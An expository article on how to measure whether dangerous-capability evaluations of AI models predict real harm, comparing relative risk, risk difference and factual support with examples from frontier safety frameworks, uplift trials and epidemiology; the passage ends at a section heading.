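# Measures for judging how well a dangerous-capability evaluation predicts real harm

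## What a capability flag is supposed to predict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could help cause serious harm, such as guiding an untrained person through laboratory work on a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, usually before a company releases a model. A result above a threshold is a flag, and the company then treats the model as having the dangerous capability. A flag typically leads to safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access.

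A capability flag is a finding about a model, but whether people are harmed depends on much besides the model. Several measures could express how strongly the flag indicates harm. Relative risk and risk difference come from epidemiology, and the degree of factual support comes from the philosophy of science, where John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed it in 1952. When harm is very rare, the same two evaluations can rank in opposite orders depending on the measure, so anyone who compares evaluations has to choose which measure to use.

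The larger developers now routinely run tests of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds first among the common elements. The thresholds usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research. The test designs vary a good deal in cost. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of members' practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the cheapest common design compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A "bottleneck" assessment tests for a specific skill, such as practical laboratory technique, whose absence experts believe holds attackers back. In a threat simulation, novices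 attempt a harmless version of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the evaluators compare their success rates. The improvement from using the model is called its uplift.

### How a score becomes a flag

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it, called a "critical capability level". Google then runs "early warning evaluations" and defines an "alert threshold", set to trip before a model could reach the critical level unnoticed between assessments. The threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores. Once a model reaches it, Google assesses how near the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. The response usually consists of safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if the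 model turns out to be far from the critical level. An analyst could therefore count either the early alert or the later finding that the model has reached the critical level as the flag, and the two will not predict harm equally well.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented pathways. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In biology, Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to the synthesis of non-novel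 weapons.

A company can flag a model because it has demonstrated a dangerous capability or because nobody can rule one out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that several developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Decisions not to flag a model also involve judgement. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach its higher "CB-2" threshold, which concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* attributes most of that conclusion to red-teaming, in which people probed the model by hand and judged the quality of its help. Google likewise acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The frameworks also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*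 that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August 2026. Flags issued under old and new versions of a framework may come from different tests, so pooling them without checking would be a mistake.

### From a flag to harm

Thresholds of this kind apply to capabilities, which are only a source of risk, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out. Several things have to happen before a capability hurts anyone. Somebody must have access to the model, intend harm, make an attempt and succeed, and the success must then have consequences as large as the harm in question. Murray and colleagues turn these steps into a product:

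Expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

If a model flagged for guiding novices through biological laboratory work is public, access is easy unless the safeguards hold. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and those who do still need materials, equipment and a place to work. They may also fail at a step where written advice is of little use, and even a successfully produced pathogen may not spread. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures the actor's existing resources as part of a ladder and the point at which the harm becomes feasible as a gate. AI adds some of the missing rungs. A novice and a well-equipped laboratory start at different heights, so the same flag can mean very different risks for the two.

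The cyber case differs at nearly every step. Attackers are numerous, they try constantly, and they can carry out an entire operation online with no physical materials. But most single attacks do limited damage, and defenders can use the same capability to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the four-factor product to nine attack scenarios. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with current AI than without it, because AI raised the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. These model estimates are tentative, but if they are roughly right, an evaluation that measures only technical success misses part of what the capability changes.

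The early steps in the chain are also the hardest to foresee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for systems whose capabilities depend on prompting and the tools around them.

### Fixing the harm, the period and the unit

Measuring how well a capability flag predicts harm requires stating which harm, within which period, and what counts as one case. Murray and colleagues choose the harm and its unit as part of their first step, and for cyber offence they use economic damage in US dollars. For biology, the harm could be an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in one year. Lowering the threshold to 100 deaths would change the base rate and might change the verdict on the same evaluation.

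The measured rate of harm depends on the unit of observation. Suppose that 20 models are in use in each of ten years, and that an attacker uses one of them to cause the harm once in that time. The harm occurs in 0.5% of cases if a case is one model deployed for one year (200 cases), but in 10% if a case is one calendar year (ten cases). Using calendar years can also make comparison impossible. A year would presumably count as flagged if at least one flagged model was available, so if that were true of every year, there would be no unflagged years to compare with.

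The analyst also needs a rule for attributing harm. If the unit is a model, the analyst has to decide which model to attribute the harm to when the attacker used three. If the unit is a calendar year, an epidemic counts even if AI played no part in it, unless the definition of the harm excludes such cases.

### The two-by-two table

With these choices made, every case falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented.

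| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No flag | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Write F for a flag and H for the harm. Five probabilities follow from the table:

- The base rate, P(H), is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs: 10 / 1,000 = 1%.
- The risk after a flag, P(H | F), is the probability of harm among flagged cases: 8 / 107, or about 7.5%.
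- The risk without a flag, P(H | not F), is the probability of harm among unflagged cases: 2 / 893, or about 0.2%.
- The hit rate, P(F | H), is the share of harmful cases that the evaluation flagged: 8 / 10 = 80%. Medical statisticians call it sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate, P(F | not H), is the share of harmless cases that the evaluation flagged: 99 / 990 = 10%.

It is easy to confuse P(H | F) with P(F | H). Both have the same eight cases on top, but the risk after a flag divides them by all flagged cases and the hit rate divides them by all harmful ones. Here the evaluation catches four harms in five, and yet more than nine flags in ten precede no harm at all. Bayes' theorem connects the two quantities:

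P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / [P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | not H) × (1 − P(H))]

The risk after a flag depends on the base rate of the harm, P(H). With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, that risk is about 7.5% when P(H) is 1%, 0.8% when P(H) is 0.1%, and 47% when P(H) is 10%. The evaluation detects the same share of harms in all three cases.

A hit in this sense also differs from detecting a capability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) defines "test sensitivity" as the rate at which tests detect a level of danger that a system can reach, and its model does not include the resulting harms. An evaluation could be perfect by that standard and still have a poor hit rate if, for instance, most attackers used older, unflagged models because they were cheaper.

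### The three measures and two invented evaluations

Relative risk is the number of times higher the risk is after a flag than without one:

Relative risk = P(H | F) / P(H | not F)

Risk difference is the amount by which the risk after a flag exceeds the risk without one:

Risk difference = P(H | F) − P(H | not F)

Factual support is the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, relative to their sum:

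Factual support = [P(F | H) − P(F | not H)] / [P(F | H) + P(F | not H)]

An uninformative flag has a relative risk of 1, and a risk difference and factual support of 0. For the table above, the relative risk is about 33, the risk difference is about 7.3 percentage points, and factual support is about 0.78. The measures are on different scales, so we can compare how they rank a set of evaluations but not the sizes of these numbers.

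For that purpose, take two invented evaluations of the same capability, with the same harm, period and unit of observation.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation A | 99% | 20% |
| Evaluation B | 30% | 1% |

Evaluation A catches almost all the harms but flags a fifth of the harmless cases, while evaluation B rarely raises a false alarm but misses most of the harms. They could be the same test with different thresholds, since lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. A company that flags a capability whenever it cannot rule it out is moving towards A.

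### Prediction and causation

All these quantities describe whether flags and harms occur together, which does not establish whether the capability causes the harm. Flags and harms can occur together when the capability is not the cause, and a capability can cause harm even when these quantities show no association.

More harm may follow flagged models for reasons other than the flagged capability. Flagged models tend to be new and popular, and heavy use brings more incidents of every kind, including some that require no dangerous capability. The flag then predicts harm, but removing the capability would prevent less of it than one might infer from the table.

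The opposite case is probably more important, because companies act on flags. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. When it released GPT-6 Cyber with a Critical rating in November 2026, it gave access only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If such restrictions work, less harm may follow flagged models than unflagged ones, and the relative risk could fall below 1 even for a capability that would be very harmful in open release. The evaluation would then look useless as a predictor because people had acted on it. Google distinguishes a model's "inherent" risk, without mitigations, from the "residual" risk that remains with them. Anyone estimating P(H | F) has to specify which risk they mean,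 and the record of deployed models is direct evidence only about residual risk.

A causal claim compares the world with the capability to the same world without it. CSIS similarly frames the task of an evaluation as finding how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. If several public models already offer the same help with few safeguards, one more likely adds little risk, as Google observes, even if its capability flag is correct.

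Threat simulations with a comparison group come closest to a causal test, particularly if the evaluators assign participants at random, but they measure an effect on a proxy task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes forecasting the results of such studies for new models by regressing uplift on public benchmark scores. This would save months of work with human subjects, but it would still predict uplift, which is several steps short of harm. Before OpenAI tracks a capability, it requires, among other conditions, that one can identify a causal pathway to a severe harm, according to the criteria reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A plausible pathway is a reasonable ground for testing, but it doesn't show how often anyone will use the capability to cause that harm.

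The kind of claim needed depends on the decision. An insurer setting a premium can use a good predictor whatever the mechanism, but a company deciding whether to remove a capability from a model needs to know what harm that would prevent.

### What current practice reports

The property at issue is predictive validity, psychometricians' term for the extent to which a test predicts later outcomes. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measures. A score on biology questions is far removed from an epidemic, so a claim that one predicts the other needs a lot of evidence.

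Most published safety benchmarks do not try to connect test results to real harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely on pass or fail rates as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. The review covers safety benchmarks in general, including tests for bias and for resistance to manipulation, so the 79% is not a figure for dangerous-capability evaluations alone.

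If a model gives a harmful answer to 30% of test prompts, that figure is a proportion of prompts. The model still counts as a single case in the two-by-two table, either flagged or not, and the 30% is none of the five probabilities above. Yu and colleagues object to benchmark authors who present such frequencies as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, and recommend plainer terms such as "observed frequency".

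They also show what it would take to go further, with a rough calculation of a platform's yearly liability for copyright infringement. A model fails on 0.6% of the relevant test prompts. They multiply this by the share of real queries that resemble those prompts (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600, to get an expected liability on the order of $10,000 a year. They describe the estimate as illustrative, and every factor after the first comes from outside the benchmark. The estimate also covers only one model, so calculating relative risk or risk difference would require a second estimate for comparable models without the flag.

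## The case for relative risk

Much of the case for applying relative risk to capability flags comes from the experience of epidemiologists, who have long used it to look for causes of disease. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* notes that studies of cause and effect often estimate a relative risk.

The case for relative risk starts with the rarity of the harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an epidemic during a year of use if the evaluation didn't flag it, and a 20 in 100,000 chance if it did. The risk difference is 0.019 percentage points, which looks negligible. The relative risk is 20, and anyone asking whether the evaluation separates dangerous models from the rest would count that as a success. Unlike the relative risk, the risk difference can never exceed the risk after a flag. When a harm is very rare, that risk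 stays low even for a good evaluation, unless false alarms are rarer still.

### Cornfield's argument about confounders

The best-known use of relative risk concerns smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because some people could inherit a constitution that made them more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. A third factor like this, which creates an association between two things because it is linked to both, is called a confounder. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009) that the excess risk among smokers was too large to be explained this way. Leppälä (2023) gives the underlying rule in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*. If a confounder fully explains an observed relative risk, its associations with the exposure and with the disease, measured as ratios,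 must each be at least as large as that relative risk.

*Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* reports that about 3% of people who smoke a pack a day for 20 years from the age of 20 die of lung cancer, compared with about 0.4% of non-smokers, which is a relative risk of about 7. To account for this, Fisher's constitution would have to be at least seven times as common among these smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk of lung cancer at least sevenfold.

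The rule follows from a little algebra. Suppose that the flag has no connection with harm except through a confounder, which is present in a share p₁ of flagged cases and a share p₀ of unflagged cases, and which multiplies the risk by g. Then

Relative risk = [1 + p₁(g − 1)] / [1 + p₀(g − 1)]

The numerator is at most g (when p₁ = 1) and the denominator is at least 1, so the relative risk cannot exceed g. It also cannot exceed p₁/p₀, because adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of a fraction greater than 1 brings the fraction closer to 1.

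Popularity is one plausible confounder of a capability flag. If 90% of flagged models and 30% of unflagged models are popular, and popularity multiplies the risk of harm by five, the formula gives a relative risk of 4.6/2.2, or about 2.1, even if the capability does nothing. An observed relative risk of 2 would therefore be weak evidence that the capability causes harm. A relative risk of 10 would be much harder to attribute to popularity, which would have to be at least ten times as common among flagged models and multiply the risk at least tenfold. As Leppälä notes, Ding and VanderWeele derived a sharper limit from the two ratios together. The largest relative risk that a confounder can produce is r × g / (r + g − 1), where r is p₁/p₀. If both ratios are 10, this limit is only 5.3. To produce a relative risk of 10, two equal ratios would each have to be about 19.5.

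A risk difference alone doesn't show how strong a confounder would have to be to explain it. A difference of 0.1 percentage points could be between risks of 10.1% and 10%, which a very weak confounder could explain, or between risks of 0.101% and 0.001%, which only a confounder with ratios above 100 could explain.

Cornfield's argument is less decisive for AI models than for cigarettes, because the likely confounders are stronger. A leading chatbot may well have a thousand times as many users as an obscure model. If each case is one model deployed for one year, popularity could easily multiply the risk by more than ten. Analysts can correct for much of this effect by comparing models with similar use, or by counting harms per million hours of use.

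General ability is a harder problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports that scores on safety benchmarks often track general capability. If nearly all the most able models receive the flag and hardly any others do, p₁/p₀ is very large, and g is the only remaining limit. A very able model could also help an attacker in ways unrelated to the flagged capability, such as translation, planning or raising money. It seems doubtful that such help could multiply the risk of an epidemic tenfold, though this is a matter of judgement. A sceptic can at least use the relative risk to see how large the effect would have to be.

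### The share of harm above the unflagged rate

Relative risk also gives the share of harm among flagged cases that exceeds what the unflagged rate would have produced:

Excess share = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

In the invented table of 1,000 cases, 2 of the 893 unflagged cases ended in harm. At that rate, the 107 flagged cases would have had about 0.24 harms. They had eight, so about 97% of those harms were in excess of the unflagged rate. Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction among the exposed. It is 50% for a relative risk of 2, and about 86% for a relative risk of 7, as with the smokers above. It depends only on the relative risk, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing how common the harm is. This would be useful after an incident, when an investigator wants to know how likely the harm was to happen anyway.

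The figure covers only harms among flagged cases. Multiplying it by the hit rate gives the excess as a share of all harms, which for the same table is 80% × 97%, or about 78%.

The excess share can be read as the share of harm caused by the capability only if the flagged models, without the capability, would have had the same rate of harm as the unflagged ones. That requires similar use, general ability and safeguards. Even then it is a net figure, because harm the capability prevents offsets harm it causes. Suppose there would have been five successful attacks on hospitals without a cyber capability, and that the capability enables ten more but helps defenders prevent four of the original five. Of the eleven attacks that occur, six (55%) are in excess of the original five, but ten would not have happened without the capability. The excess share is thus a lower limit on the share that the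 capability caused, and equals it only if the capability never prevents the harm.

### Does the ratio carry over to new settings?

Supporters of relative measures often add that a ratio estimated for one country, year or group of attackers is more likely than a difference to hold for another where the harm is more or less common. Whether the ratio holds depends on how the capability produces harm.

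One capability might make attempts more likely to succeed, raising the success rate from 1% to 3%, with at most one attempt a year. Another might open a separate route to the same harm, with its own risk of 0.2% a year, whatever happens on the existing routes. For simplicity, both examples assume that the evaluation flags every model with the capability and no others.

| Setting | Risk without a flag | Risk after a flag | Relative risk | Risk difference (points) |
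|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Capability triples the chance of success* | | | | |
| 1% chance of an attempt | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3 | 0.02 |
| 10% chance of an attempt | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 50% chance of an attempt | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3 | 1.0 |
| *Capability opens a separate route* | | | | |
| Existing routes carry a 0.01% risk | 0.01% | 0.21% | 21 | 0.2 |
| Existing routes carry a 0.1% risk | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 |
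| Existing routes carry a 1% risk | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

When the capability triples an attempt's chance of success, the relative risk is 3 however often people try. An analyst who measured a difference of 0.02 percentage points where attempts were rare, and added it to the 0.5% risk where they were common, would predict 0.52% instead of 1.5%. When the capability instead opens a separate route to harm, the difference barely changes as attempts become more common, but the relative risk falls from 21 to 1.2. The middle row is the same for both mechanisms, so an analyst with data from that setting alone could not tell which measure to apply elsewhere.

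Parkkinen (2025), in *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care*, illustrates the separate route with Russian roulette. One round has a one-in-six chance of killing the player. Among people who have a 1% chance of dying of something else in the same period, playing raises the risk of death by 16.5 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, playing raises the risk by only 15 points, since more of the players would have died anyway. The relative risk drops from 17.5 to 2.5. Multiplying the 10% risk by 17.5 would give an impossible 175% chance of death. The ratio of the survival probabilities is five-sixths in both groups. Parkkinen concludes that no measure carries over by default, but that for exposures that can only raise a risk, the survival ratio depends least on how common the outcome already is. For rare harms, a constant survival ratio means a nearly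 constant risk difference.

Meder, Wu and Rebitschek (2025), in *Causal analysis of absolute and relative risk reductions*, reach a compatible result using the theory of causal models. In the trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 0.88% of the placebo group and 0.04% of the vaccinated group developed Covid-19, a reduction of 0.84 percentage points, or 95%. Suppose that doctors then vaccinate 1,000 health workers, 10% of whom would otherwise fall ill. Subtracting 0.84 percentage points predicts about 92 cases, while a 95% reduction predicts five. Using the difference means assuming that the vaccine removes a fixed amount of risk. It is much more plausible that a vaccine blocks a fixed proportion of infections, which is the assumption behind using the relative reduction.

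This vaccine example is tempting support for relative risk, but it concerns a cause that prevents harm. For causes that produce harm, Meder and colleagues show that the relative increase is no longer the measure of causal strength. If the new cause and the old ones act independently, the right measure is

Causal power = (risk with the cause − risk without it) / (1 − risk without it)

When the risk without the cause is tiny, the denominator of causal power is almost 1, so causal power almost equals the risk difference. The reasoning that supports using a ratio for vaccines therefore supports using something close to a risk difference for a capability that opens a separate route to harm.

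Misuse of AI probably involves both mechanisms. Murray and colleagues calculate expected damage from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage per success, which favours using the ratio. If a capability multiplies the number of actors by 1.2, the attempts per actor by 1.5 and the chance of success by 2, expected damage rises 3.6-fold from any starting point. But a multiplier measured on one group of attackers need not hold for another. A 1% chance of success for a novice could triple, but a 40% chance for an expert could not, because it would exceed 100%. And if a novice had essentially no chance without the model, the capability is more like a new route to harm than a multiplier.

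The relative risk also depends on how the harm is defined. Suppose the annual probability of an epidemic caused by an attack is 0.01% without the capability and 0.03% with it, a relative risk of 3. If the analyst also counts natural epidemics, which have an annual probability of 1%, the totals are about 1.01% and 1.03%. The relative risk falls to 1.02, although the capability is just as dangerous. A ratio from a setting with few natural epidemics would therefore not apply to one with many, unless the definition excludes them.

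Decisions depend on absolute risks, but the risk ratio can still be a better basis for them than the risk difference when the ratio is the one that stays stable across populations. Parkkinen points out that decision-makers rarely have a difference measured in the population they care about. They can instead estimate that population's risk without the exposure and multiply it by a ratio measured elsewhere to get the risk with the exposure. In medicine, this requires only a count of how often the outcome occurs in unexposed people. For an AI-assisted epidemic, there may be nothing to count, so the analyst has to rely on forecasts.

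### Uplift as a multiple

AI researchers already use a different kind of ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes the uplift ratio, people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, as the primary measure of harmful uplift. The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways, and a multiple is easy for non-specialists to understand. The paper also suggests that regulators could require a review once the ratio passes a set value. In the published studies it lists, the ratio ranges from 0.94, for teams planning biological attacks, to about 2.5.

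That highest figure comes from a 2025 trial in which Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Participants in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

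| | Average score | Multiple of control score |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a multiple of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, and that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's multiple was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out needing its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The company concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need them.

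The multiple depends heavily on the control group. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a multiple of only 4, so the model could not have reached the threshold of 5. It also could not have reached a raw uplift of 0.8, if that means the difference between the scores, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The control score is also uncertain. If it had been 12% or 38%, the ends of the stated range, the multiple for Opus 4 would have been about 5.3 or 1.7. The multiple also depends on how the plans are graded. Claude Sonnet 3.7's multiple was 2.1 in its own system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), but 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

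Multiples remained in use after this trial. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a multiple of 1.97 for a task on reconstructing a virus. Trials with human participants were uncommon, however. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had published earlier studies.

The 2.53 figure is a ratio of average marks, not of probabilities of success, so it shouldn't be read as a relative risk of harm. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical failure, so arguably nobody in any group produced a workable plan, and a ratio of success rates would be zero divided by zero. Average marks can also greatly understate the effect on success. Suppose that individual marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points and that a plan works only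 if it scores at least 90%. With averages of 25% and 63%, about 0.0007% of unaided plans and 3.6% of aided ones would work, a ratio of nearly 5,000. That number depends on the assumed curve and shouldn't be relied on, but it shows how much the two ratios can differ.

The comparison groups also differ, since relative risk compares flagged models with unflagged ones, while the trial compared a model against basic internet resources. If we treat Opus 4 as flagged and Sonnet 4 as unflagged, the ratio of their scores is only 1.5.

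Finally, a plan is one step toward harm. If the same share of plans led to harm in both groups, that share would cancel out and the true ratio of success rates would also be the ratio of harm rates, which is an advantage of ratios over differences. But the cancellation fails if the model also increases the number of attackers, if safeguards stop some of them, or if laboratory skill matters more than the plan. A trial in which novices do the laboratory work themselves could help settle the last question. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real attacks and says it is unsure how measured uplift translates into the real world.

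Relative risk is also hard to interpret when nobody in the control group succeeds. Meder and colleagues consider this a drawback of the relative increase, which is undefined when the effect never occurs without the cause. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* instead treats an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. That is sensible if unaided people cannot do the task, but a small trial can hardly show that they can't. If none of ten unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

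### What a ratio leaves out

The main objection to relative risk is that it doesn't show how much harm is at stake. As Parkkinen notes, a relative risk of 2 is compatible with any difference in risk from almost nothing up to 50 percentage points. A flag that signals a doubled risk gets the same score whether the baseline risk is one in a billion or one in ten. Experiments suggest that readers often mistake a large ratio for a large danger.

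Defenders can reply that Cornfield never offered the ratio for that purpose. The 1959 paper stated that "both the absolute and the relative measures serve a purpose". According to the rest of the passage, as quoted in *Relative risk reduction*, the relative measure helps judge whether an association might be non-causal, and the absolute measure helps judge the public health importance of an effect already known to be causal. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* identifies this passage as the source of epidemiologists' habit of using ratios to assess causes and differences to assess impact.

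The reply is sound, but a company or regulator can't tell from the ratio alone how much additional harm to expect from flagged models. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 1 in 100,000 for each unflagged model in use, a relative risk of 20 means 19 additional epidemics a year for every 100,000 flagged models in use. If the unflagged risk is one in a billion, the same relative risk means 19 additional epidemics a year for every billion flagged models.

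## The case for risk difference

The risk difference shows how much additional harm to expect from flagged models, which a developer needs to know when choosing safeguards. Sprenger and Stegenga (2017), in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, defend it for use in medicine, where ratios dominate. They cite a survey in which 75% of a large sample of medical and epidemiological articles reported only relative measures, and a *British Medical Journal* editorial that advised authors to report relative risks unless they had a convincing reason not to. They prefer the "absolute risk reduction", the risk difference for a treatment that lowers a risk. Their three arguments concern how people misread ratios, what a rational decision requires, and how to measure the strength of a cause.

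### How people misread ratios

The Helsinki Heart Study tested whether the drug gemfibrozil prevents heart disease. Over five years, 4.1% of the control group had a cardiac event such as a heart attack, compared with 2.7% of the men who took the drug. The drug therefore reduced the risk by 34% in relative terms, or by 1.4 percentage points.

Bobbio and colleagues used these results in an experiment with physicians. They described one drug as reducing the risk by 34% and another by 1.4 percentage points, without revealing that both figures came from the same data on the same drug. The physicians were much more likely to prescribe the first. Sprenger and Stegenga concede that this doesn't prove the physicians made a mistake in reasoning, because they didn't know the control group's risk and so couldn't have worked out that the figures were equivalent.

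In an experiment, Malenka and colleagues told patients that the risk of dying within a year was 50% without treatment, and that a medication would cut this risk by 50%. Asked how many deaths the medication would prevent if 100 people took it, only 28.2% of participants gave the correct answer, 25. Another 47.7% said 50, and most of the others said they didn't know. Sprenger and Stegenga call the error a reference class fallacy. People apply the percentage to everyone who takes the drug, when it applies only to those who would otherwise have died.

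This is good evidence against publishing a percentage reduction alone, but it is weaker evidence about capability flags. A flag usually goes with an increase in risk, and someone who hears that the risk is 20 times as high can't make quite the same mistake, though they may still take a large multiple for a large danger. Malenka and colleagues also tested whether people could convert a relative figure, not whether they respond sensibly to a difference of a few in 100,000. In *Measuring Effectiveness*, Stegenga (2015) discusses a similar worry, that patients who see only tiny absolute effects might irrationally refuse a treatment, but he thinks relative figures mislead people more. He also reports that people judge treatments more accurately when they see both measures, or the absolute one alone, than when they see only the relative one. An evaluator could therefore avoid most of the problem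 by publishing the risk after a flag and the risk without one, from which anyone can calculate both measures.

### The expected-utility proof

The second argument is a proof, and it does not depend on how people read numbers. Suppose that a patient must choose between treatments A and B, which cost a and b, counting side effects as costs. Recovery, Y, is worth u to the patient, and failure to recover is worth u′. The expected utility (EU) of a treatment is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, minus its cost:

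EU(A) = P(Y | A) × u + [1 − P(Y | A)] × u′ − a

Collecting the terms that contain P(Y | A) gives

EU(A) = P(Y | A) × (u − u′) + u′ − a

The same steps give EU(B). When we subtract it, the u′ on its own cancels:

EU(A) − EU(B) = [P(Y | A) − P(Y | B)] × (u − u′) − (a − b)

If recovery is worth more than failure, A is the better choice if and only if this quantity is positive, which means that

P(Y | A) − P(Y | B) > (a − b) / (u − u′)

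The left side is the difference between the two probabilities, and the right side is the extra cost of A divided by the stakes (the gap in value between the two outcomes). Someone who knows the cost and the stakes needs only the difference in probabilities to decide.

To see why a ratio is not enough, write RR for P(Y | A) / P(Y | B). The difference equals P(Y | B) × (RR − 1), so the condition becomes

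P(Y | B) × (RR − 1) > (a − b) / (u − u′)

Whether A is worth its extra cost depends on the starting probability, P(Y | B), as well as the ratio. For any given ratio, A is not worth the cost if that probability is low enough. With the same ratio and a higher starting probability, A is worth it if the stakes are large compared with the cost.

For a developer deciding whether to add safeguards to a flagged model, let c be their yearly cost, including the value of any legitimate use they block, and let L be the loss if the harm occurs. Adding them is worthwhile if and only if

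P(H | no safeguards) − P(H | safeguards) > c / L

Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million a year and the harm would cost $100 billion, so c / L is 10 in 100,000. The developer has two flagged models, and the safeguards would cut the yearly risk from either one by 90%.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without safeguards | 20 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Risk with safeguards | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2 in 100,000 |
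| Ratio of the two risks | 10 | 10 |
| Difference | 18 in 100,000 | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Expected loss avoided | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| Worth $10 million? | Yes | No |

Safeguards usually have more than one effect. Stegenga gives a version of the argument that accounts for this by multiplying the change in each effect's probability by that effect's value and adding up the results. For instance, refusing questions about software flaws might prevent some attacks but also make it harder for defenders to find the flaws first. If the refusals lower the yearly probability of a major attack by 18 in 100,000 through one route and raise it by 9 in 100,000 through the other, the net reduction is 9 in 100,000. The developer then avoids an expected loss of $9 million, so the $10 million is no longer worth spending. One could not combine the two ratios this way without knowing the starting risks.

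The proof assumes that the risk difference is the effect of the action. That is usually reasonable in a randomised trial, but the risk difference for a capability flag compares two groups of models, which may differ in other ways. It equals the benefit of safeguards only if they would reduce the risk from flagged models to the rate for unflagged ones. Suppose the risk is 20 in 100,000 for flagged models and 1 in 100,000 for unflagged ones, and 12 of the 19 additional cases occur because flagged models are more popular. Safeguards that completely blocked the capability would then lower the risk by only 7 in 100,000. A developer who used 19 in the formula would overestimate the benefit and could buy safeguards that are not worth their cost.

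The proof about ratios is an argument only against reporting a ratio by itself, because a developer who knows the ratio and either of the two risks can calculate the difference. Hoefer and Krauss, and later Jäntgen, discuss what the argument implies for reporting.

### Flagged cases per additional harm

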